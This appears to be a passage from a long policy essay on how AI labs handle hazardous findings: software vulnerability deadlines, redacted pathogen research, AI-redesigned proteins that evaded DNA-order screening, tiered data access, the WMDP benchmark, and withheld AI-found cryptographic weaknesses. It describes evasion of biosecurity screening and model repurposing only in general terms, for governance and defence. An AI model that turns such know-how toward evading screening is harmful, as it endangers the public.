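Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice, although its 30-day deadline is less strict than Google's will be because it allows extensions. Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. That promise may matter more to overstretched volunteers than the deadline, since 200 reports with 45 days each are harder to handle than ten with 30 days each.

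Anthropic has not always enforced its deadlines. When it announced the new ones, it had not yet published reports of serious flaws that were past the old 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. This protected users from the publication of unpatched flaws, but maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect another extension.

### Separate flaws that are serious together

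If a deadline depends on a flaw's severity, someone has to rate that severity correctly, which is difficult when the danger comes from combining the flaw with another. Suppose one flaw in an online shop's software lets any visitor see a customer's internal account number, and a second lets anyone with that number change the delivery address on an order. A reviewer might rate the first flaw low because the number is useless by itself, and the second medium because outsiders should not have the number. But together, the flaws let a stranger redirect any customer's parcels.

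Attackers call this chaining, and Mythos Preview's four-flaw browser exploit is a real example. Under Anthropic's new policy, the shop's maintainers would get 45 days for each flaw, although 30 might be more appropriate for the pair. They might also decide that the first flaw is too minor to fix. If Anthropic then published it, anyone who already knew about the second could combine the two.

Scoring flaws one at a time will often miss the danger of several used together. Anthropic's ledger can hold three severity ratings for a flaw, from Claude, a security firm and the maintainers, but all three apply to that flaw alone. The record has no separate field for other flaws that an attacker could combine with it. A careful reviewer could mention a chain in the description, but the process doesn't require anyone to look for one.

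Raising every score would not solve the problem, because maintainers learn little about what to fix first if nearly everything is urgent. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' rating when they disagree about severity. Maintainers know their own software best, but they may not know about a flaw in another project that would make a flaw in their software more dangerous.

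Project Zero avoids part of the problem by giving every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich's reason is that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. She accepts that companies can often reasonably leave minor flaws unfixed. Her team also reports only flaws with substantial severity, so the company may never learn of a minor flaw that forms part of a chain.

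Defenders can break a chain by repairing any one of its flaws. In the shop example, the maintainers could stop the attack by hiding the account numbers, even if the second flaw took months to fix. A laboratory that knows of thousands of unpatched flaws could have a model search them for chains, then ask maintainers to start with the flaws that appear in the most chains. Anthropic is well placed to do this because it has findings from 680 projects, while most maintainers see only their own. None of the three companies' policies requires such a search. Anthropic's exception for patterns across many projects covers the same flaw recurring, not different flaws that work together.

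### Project Glasswing

Chains of flaws that span several organisations are harder to find if each organisation has to keep its findings to itself. Partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, initially worked under such a restriction. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, which used the model to look for flaws in important software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity.

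The original terms kept findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the partners had pushed for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. But a flaw in one company's software can endanger its customers and any other company that uses the same code. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

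Anthropic loosened the terms in May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now share findings with people outside the programme, including security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners may also share tools and code and reveal that they belong to the programme. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which means allowing time for a repair and leaving out details that would help an attacker.

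The change lets partners warn others but does not require them to. Partners also keep a head start, since they can search their own software with the model while others have to wait for a warning. Anthropic defends the head start as a way to strengthen important systems before attackers get similar models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, which reduced the imbalance somewhat. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened applications for three levels of access to its most capable models for security work.

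That month Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. Outsiders cannot tell how much the project has reduced that risk, because Anthropic has published totals and examples from the partners' work but no list of which flaws the partners found and have since repaired.

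## Biological and chemical designs and release to approved readers

No patch can make a dangerous virus or poison safe, so delaying publication helps less than it does with software flaws. If a laboratory waits 90 days before publishing the design of a more contagious virus, readers can then do as much harm with it as if it had been published immediately. The delay helps only if someone uses it to develop a vaccine, a treatment or a means of detection, which can take years and may fail. Withholding the design permanently also has a drawback, because the scientists working on those defences may need it.

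Managed access is meant to give those scientists the dangerous details without making them public. The laboratory publishes its work without the details and shares them only with applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

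US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication and could only advise. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and that only scientists who needed those details receive them. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that the journals and the researchers at first agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked.

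Nobody set up a system for release to approved readers in time. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded in February that it could not be done quickly. Export rules were one obstacle. At the end of the meeting, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

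The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full, and it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. In *March 29‐30, 2012 Meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the board explained that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and it cited new evidence that knowing the specific mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as harmful as the originals and that the data might not immediately help surveillance.

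Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that members had also found they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, alleged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health had endorsed full publication in April. Both papers were out by the end of June.

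The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the original papers were safe to publish. A member who most wanted managed access, but preferred full publication to keeping the details from everyone, could have voted for redaction in December and publication in March without changing their mind about the danger. The board still urged the government to develop a system of controlled access. Such a system could have held further results that Fouchier had told the board about. The board advised him to leave out of the paper any information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

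### A drug-design model turned to toxicity

Ten years later, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, faced a similar choice about molecules that software had designed. The company's software normally looked for potential medicines and avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scientists made it seek toxicity instead, to prepare a talk for a conference on chemical and biological threats. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

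These were only predictions. Nobody made the new molecules, and the scientists deliberately did not investigate how to make them. A would-be poisoner with the list would still have had to work out which predictions were right, obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being killed by it.

Urbina and colleagues published a general account of the experiment and a chart of the results but left out the structures of the new molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data hazard and published the idea hazard. They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again. Publishing the idea was useful because it alerted other companies with similar software that they might need to control access to it. The list of molecules would have been much less useful to those companies, so there was a good case for withholding it completely.

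### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

The choice is harder when other scientists need the dangerous material, as with a study of the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether such proteins would get past the checks.

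Researchers used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. They ran the variants through four screening programs and used other software to predict which were most likely to work like the originals. The screening programs could not detect the variants reliably. After updates, they caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

The researchers did not make any of the harmful proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have done any damage. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier that took part in the work, said that a team cannot make the proteins just to find out whether they are effective weapons. He was speaking at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

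Delaying publication worked for the screening programs much as it does for other software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the study's senior author, says the team and its partners worked in confidence for ten months and published only after suppliers had widely adopted the updates. The updates repaired the screening but left the proteins as dangerous as before. If 3% of the most likely variants still get through, an attacker could generate 1,000 of them without knowing which 30 or so to order. The study's data on what the programs missed could help the attacker choose.

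Other researchers needed the same data to check the results and improve the screening. The officials and biosecurity specialists whom Microsoft consulted disagreed about how much to release. Diggans had seen similar disagreements when his company and Microsoft prepared a report on their pilot project. Reviewers' opinions tended to reflect their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had outsized influence because information could be removed until every reviewer was satisfied. With managed access, a cautious reviewer can ask that information be limited to approved readers instead of deleted.

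The team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to hold the sensitive material. IBBIS sorts it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. To apply for access, researchers must state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved researchers must sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

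The restriction has no fixed end date. IBBIS can lift it when the risks subside, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Leaving the release date open is reasonable because nobody can predict when the material will stop being useful to an attacker. But an open-ended restriction can outlast its purpose if nobody has to justify it again. Reviewing each tier on a fixed schedule, say every two years, would guard against this without committing IBBIS to publish.

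*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The researchers found an organisation to run the system and paid for it before publication, so the system the H5N1 board had wanted now exists for at least one paper.

### Checking the applicants

A committee also needs a way to tell whether an applicant is legitimate. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks that become stricter as the risk rises. The scheme is designed for access to AI tools, but a laboratory could also use it for documents and data.

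| Risk | Who may have a full copy | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | No check |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation |
| Medium | The same, if they have a reason for access | Also call them or inspect official identification, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work |
| High | The same, if a specific project requires access | Also inspect funding documents, confirm the institution's support or speak to a colleague who knows the plans |

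Carter and Butchello would relax the requirements for an AI tool by one level if users could only send it questions over the internet, because the host could then monitor its use. A laboratory has less reason to relax its checks on a document, because anyone with a copy can read it unobserved.

These checks are better at establishing identity than intent. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Someone in his position would have had an affiliation, publications and a plausible project. Vetting can keep out strangers and impostors, but it helps against a malicious insider mainly by recording who received what.

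### Restricting pathogen data

Managed access could also begin earlier, with the data from which AI systems learn to produce biological designs. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels that would apply only to newly created data.

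| Level | Data, in general terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on what makes some viruses a threat to animals or able to cross between species | Only for people with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses more dangerous to people | Only for approved uses |
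| 4 | Data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Only after advance screening |

The argument depends on whether models need such data to become dangerous, and some evidence suggests they do. Developers left viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. Leaving dangerous data out of training therefore achieves less if anyone can obtain the data and train the model on it later.

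Some models, however, need only genetic sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive, without experimental data on what the viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses to test and accept that they would have to revise them if models could learn enough from sequences. Level 1 is also broad for a set meant to be narrow, since it includes new sequences from a great many ordinary viruses, although its controls are light. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports tiered access to data but regards how broadly to apply it as an open question.

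Level 1 explicitly includes protein structures predicted by software, so the scheme would cover some AI outputs as well as laboratory measurements. One of the main arguments for the scheme is that good biological data are expensive to produce and come from relatively few places, but controlling the laboratories will be less effective if AI systems can cheaply produce useful substitutes for the data.

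Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with clear, technical rules, to run the scheme. Researchers would classify their data before collecting any. A committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the US policy on dual-use research, the rules would also bind privately funded scientists.

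The group would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because health researchers would need data immediately. The exemption would have to take effect almost automatically. Committees at the National Institutes of Health have taken months to consider requests for human genetic data, and a similar delay could outlast the critical phase of an epidemic.

### Questions that sit near dangerous knowledge

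Sometimes a laboratory can avoid vetting readers by publishing a harmless substitute. Developers want to test whether their models know things that would help someone make a weapon, but publishing the most dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security.

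Specialists first worked out how someone might develop a weapon or carry out an attack. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous steps, is closely related to them or forms part of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked the questions, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They judged the remaining questions safe enough for anyone to download. Researchers use the questions to test models and to see whether they can remove hazardous knowledge from them.

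A hypothetical bank wants to know whether job applicants could open its vault, but it does not want to print the method in an exam. It instead asks how combination locks work and which tools locksmiths carry. An applicant who knows nothing about locks will fail and is probably no threat, but one who passes may be a burglar or a hobbyist. Similarly, a low score on WMDP is fairly reassuring, while a high score may show only that a model knows a lot of ordinary science. As the experts move a question further from the dangerous knowledge, it becomes safer to publish but less informative about the model.

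A set of a thousand individually harmless questions could still reveal which subjects specialists consider important for making a weapon, so the experts would also have to check which topics the set covers most heavily.

Developers can use harmless substitutes in tests because they need only a rough estimate of a model's knowledge. But a vaccine researcher who needs a particular dataset cannot use a similar, harmless one, so managed access is still necessary for some material despite its problems.

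### Fairness, replication, leaks and cost

Committees may trust applicants with a famous university's email address and be suspicious of those from a new laboratory in a poor country. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. This could damage security as well as fairness. The H5N1 board noted that preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely, and a country that cannot see research on the viruses it has reported has less reason to report the next one.

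Several interviewees called for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to evaluate applications instead of relying on automated checks. Another participant in the project stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. Publishing the criteria would help rejected applicants challenge a decision. Distrust between countries is harder to overcome. A platform run by the US government might put off foreign scientists, and one interviewee said that some researchers would hesitate to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. An international non-profit such as IBBIS may avoid some of this suspicion, but its committee still has to decide which institutions to trust.

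Restrictions also make research harder to check. Most scientific journals require authors to share their data, partly so that anyone can look for mistakes. Under managed access, only approved readers can look, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from explaining a mistake in public. The argument for managed access is that it allows some independent checking, while complete redaction allows none. Carter and Butchello recommend accepting peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A laboratory could go further and let approved critics publish their conclusions, provided they left out the hazardous details.

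The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers and the length of the restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a document in any year, independently of the others. With 50 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years. With 500 readers, it is 39% in the first year. An indefinite restriction therefore needs a short list of readers or strong protection against copying.

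Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that data holders log who opens what, watch for unusual downloads, plant decoy records and hide a different mark in each copy so that officials can trace a leak. For the most sensitive data, they recommend a secure research environment, in which scientists send their programs to the data and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already analyse patients' health records this way, but existing systems were not built for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. A secure environment also suits a large dataset better than a short design, which a reader may be able to memorise or copy by hand.

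Vetting also takes staff and money. One small organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies had built a tool for testing DNA screening and wanted to share its data in tiers. It expected to spend time on every applicant and perhaps to pay lawyers to draft agreements and deal with export rules. Applicants may also face delays. Scientists may wait up to 30 days for approval to use restricted keywords or sequences on Biohub's biological AI platform, according to its *Request for Research Access*.

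Simple arrangements can be cheap. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* accompanies a public database of 1,196 models. The research group removed information about safeguards from the database, but anyone with a legitimate interest can request that information by email. For more hazardous material, funders could pay for shared platforms so that each laboratory would not need its own lawyers and committee.

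The burden also depends on how much material needs protection. Holtcamp describes two reviews of biological research by humans. In one, an initial screening flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries as having dual-use potential. In the other, it flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations as possibly of serious concern, but after a closer examination the reviewers decided that nobody could readily use any of the flagged projects to harm the public. If AI systems produced 10,000 designs and a screening flagged 2% of them, specialists would have 200 to examine. They could manage that once, but probably not every week, so a laboratory that generates designs continuously would need to limit what it keeps as well as who may read it.

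## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI and the decision to withhold

Defenders can replace a weak cryptographic algorithm, much as they patch software, but this can take years and doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Within one week in late 2026, Anthropic published a set of cryptography results that its models had found, and then Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding others.

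Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret exchange private messages. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. An attacker who wanted to work out the private key from the public one would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. In RSA, the problem is splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and in elliptic-curve cryptography it involves points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions "shaky". A large enough quantum computer could solve both, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Two standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of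 dimensions. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signing messages. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes such grids as easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one.

### The lattice papers

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent outside cryptographers and the US government draft results about lattices that unreleased Claude models had found. It published four papers on 30 November so that other researchers could check the work, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. These lattices have a repeating pattern that makes them efficient to use. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices,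 which are slower to use but may give attackers less to exploit.

The attack is faster than earlier ones only in the sense that its cost grows more slowly as the lattice gets bigger. Suppose that *n* measures the size of each building block of the lattice, and that the two attacks follow these invented formulas:

**Old attack: 2^(n/2) operations**

**New attack: 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²) operations**

| Size of each block (n) | Old attack | New attack |
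|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

The new attack outperforms the old one at a block size of 8,192, but neither is feasible at that size, because even 2¹²⁸ operations are more than all the world's computers could perform. At 256, the block size that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, the new attack is far worse than the old one.

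In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside experts estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also never approach the sizes at which the attack might be effective, because their designers increase security by adding more blocks rather than enlarging each block. Extra blocks greatly increase the computation the attack needs.

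Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical threat and concluded that it could not. However, the company wrote that the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, in an announcement reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The review group thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but left open whether they would make the standards any easier to break as people use them.

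### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The review group has 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia, who serve in a personal capacity. It advises on disclosure, communication with affected parties and planning for broken encryption, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to the group on social media and then had to explain that it was independent of his employer.

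When the group appeared, it did not specify on its website how it would choose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. Its statement on the lattice papers does not settle these questions. The group welcomed this kind of research "with responsible disclosure of the results", but did not say whether it had advised Anthropic to publish or what would have happened if it had objected.

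The group did advise organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the systems in use today with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme. It also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. The effort matters because a failed attack is evidence of a system's strength only if readers know how hard the laboratory tried.

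Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarises Drake's account of the review, taken from a report by another news site, Unchained. Drake is a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network. He said that Anthropic had sent out about 26 results, and that its estimate of the number of operations the attack needed fell from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication. He also said that the company had planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then moved it to Monday, five days after the original date. The review group's statement confirms the dates of 16 and 30 November but mentions no earlier plan, so the two delays rest on Drake's account, reported at third hand.

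### The warnings of 2 December and the joint statement

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the US government warned the public about different discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US government systems, called for an immediate transition to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it issued a joint statement with the White House's national cyber director and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

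Readers interpreted the two documents differently. Two days later, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the NSA urged an immediate acceleration, while the authorities called for closer coordination between government and industry and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes the joint statement as urgent too, because it also told organisations to move immediately.

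Immediate action can make sense against a threat that is not immediate. Suppose a hospital will finish changing its encryption in 2029, and its records must stay private for ten years. A record it sends just before the change must stay private until 2039. If someone breaks the old algorithm in 2034, anyone who recorded the transmission can read the record. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the NSA has revealed that US adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The hospital therefore has good reason to hurry in 2026, although nobody can read its records yet.

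On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI explained what had led to the warnings. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

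The companies also did not name the affected algorithms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. The centre's statements are better evidence than the companies' word alone, but Whitehouse gave no figure for how much easier the discovery made an attack.

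### The reported pause

Several news outlets reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to stop looking for such weaknesses. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs. Faisal, citing the same outlet, writes that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI systems on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

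On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the request had come from the NSA. According to its sources, the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) added in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the laboratories had been talking since the summer, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. He wrote that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied.

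Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request (published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering stricter rules, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and a right for the agency to see significant findings first.

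All four reports depend on unnamed sources, and some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, and they described their testing in the present tense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming the story when he told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to make decisions about such work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It denied wanting to slow technological progress and described its work with the laboratories as protection against foreign spies (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*). That denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause. The NSA therefore probably made some such request, but how far it extended and whether the companies felt free to refuse are much less certain.

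Anthropic shared and published the lattice results in November, so if it did pause in October, the pause may have covered only new research or only attacks on algorithms in current use.

### Why one set of results came out and the other did not

In both cases, the results came from unreleased models and the US government saw them in advance, so neither fact explains the difference between the cases. The usual criteria for judging an output are more helpful.

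| Criterion | Lattice attack | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography affected | Standards that organisations are starting to adopt | Algorithms in wide use |
| What an attacker would need | A large quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Not public |
| What the details would give defenders | Help in choosing between types of lattice and designing new schemes | Help in deciding which systems to move first and in checking the replacements |
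| Remedy | Better parameters or different mathematics, if the attack improves | Replacing the algorithms, which takes years |
| Signs that others could find it | OpenAI's work has led to a separate attack on structured lattices | Two laboratories separately found weaknesses, though perhaps not the same ones |

Publishing the lattice attack added almost no risk in the short term, because no reader could carry it out. Its details were also valuable to defenders, who must decide how far to trust structured lattices before building the next generation of systems on them. For the withheld weaknesses, a short warning gives defenders much of the benefit, since they need to move to post-quantum cryptography however the attack works. The method itself would be more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

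This explanation is incomplete, because in both cases the worry is about what someone might do with the idea later. The companies described the withheld weaknesses as no immediate threat, and the review group expected the lattice attack to improve. The cases probably differ in how much improvement an attacker would need. Anyone can work out that the lattice attack is hundreds of orders of magnitude from being practical. VandeHei reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the withheld methods may be close enough to practical use that publishing them would start a race to finish them.

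A more suspicious explanation is that the NSA wants to use the weaknesses itself. Its call for everyone to migrate counts against this, because migration would eventually make the weaknesses useless. But migration is slow, and an intelligence agency could gain a lot in the meantime. Outsiders cannot rule this out without knowing how much computation the attacks require, when the laboratories found them, and what the companies would have published if the government had left the decision to them.

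### The case for secrecy during migration

The argument for withholding a method is simplest when a replacement already exists, because every month of secrecy lets more organisations switch before attackers learn how to break the old algorithm. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and the infrastructure company Cloudflare has promised to switch all its products and internal systems by 2027. US and British authorities have set a broader target of the start of 2031.

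Secrecy may not last that long. According to one of Reuters' sources, some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, one commentator expects open Chinese models to make similar discoveries six to nine months after American laboratories, while Mowshowitz thinks 12 months is more likely. If the lag is 90 days, someone else could have the method by early March 2027, perhaps before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished migrating. A lag of 12 months would give companies that migrate by mid-2027 a better chance of finishing in time. On any of these estimates, others would probably have the method well before the slowest organisations finish migrating in 2030.

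These are estimates of general ability, so someone could take longer to find this particular method, or find it sooner through a lucky idea. The head start began when the laboratories made their discoveries, and because they are withholding those dates, outsiders cannot tell how much of it remains. The laboratories have some reason to keep the dates secret, since they would help a rival estimate what level of model it needs, but they would also help defenders judge how quickly they have to act.

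A pause in research goes further than withholding a result. Its supporters argue that laboratories may not be able to keep determined spies out, and that spies cannot steal a method nobody has found. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, replied that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz thinks Soghoian overstates the point, because governments can in practice restrict much of this work. He estimates that a pause by the three leading laboratories would provide between a few months and a year or two of extra time. But models would keep improving at everything else during the pause, so a laboratory that resumed the work could quickly find many weaknesses.

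### The case for open cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptography. Cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser argues that confidence in an algorithm should come from its surviving these attempts, not from an absence of known attacks. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery from spreading.

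Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond to it, but she distinguishes this from slowing down discovery itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in the statement in which they announced that they would withhold their methods. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed alongside her article, but her distinction does not depend on her authority, because a laboratory can keep looking for weaknesses while being careful about what it publishes.

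Much of the public opposition is also directed at limits on research. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the US government more exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think such controls would harm national security.

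The lattice papers have weakened long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA just as governments are telling everyone to adopt them. If American laboratories paused testing of these standards, they could miss an improved attack until after organisations had spent years installing the new algorithms. Altman said on the podcast that people who design new algorithms need to look for attacks on them, and that some of those attacks will also work against older ones. A blanket ban on finding attacks would therefore make the replacements harder to trust.

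Having only the small team working with the NSA test the replacements, as supporters of restrictions might suggest, would be better than no testing but would exclude many of the people best able to do it. AI companies employ foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. The review group, which has members on three continents, would have trouble working under such rules.

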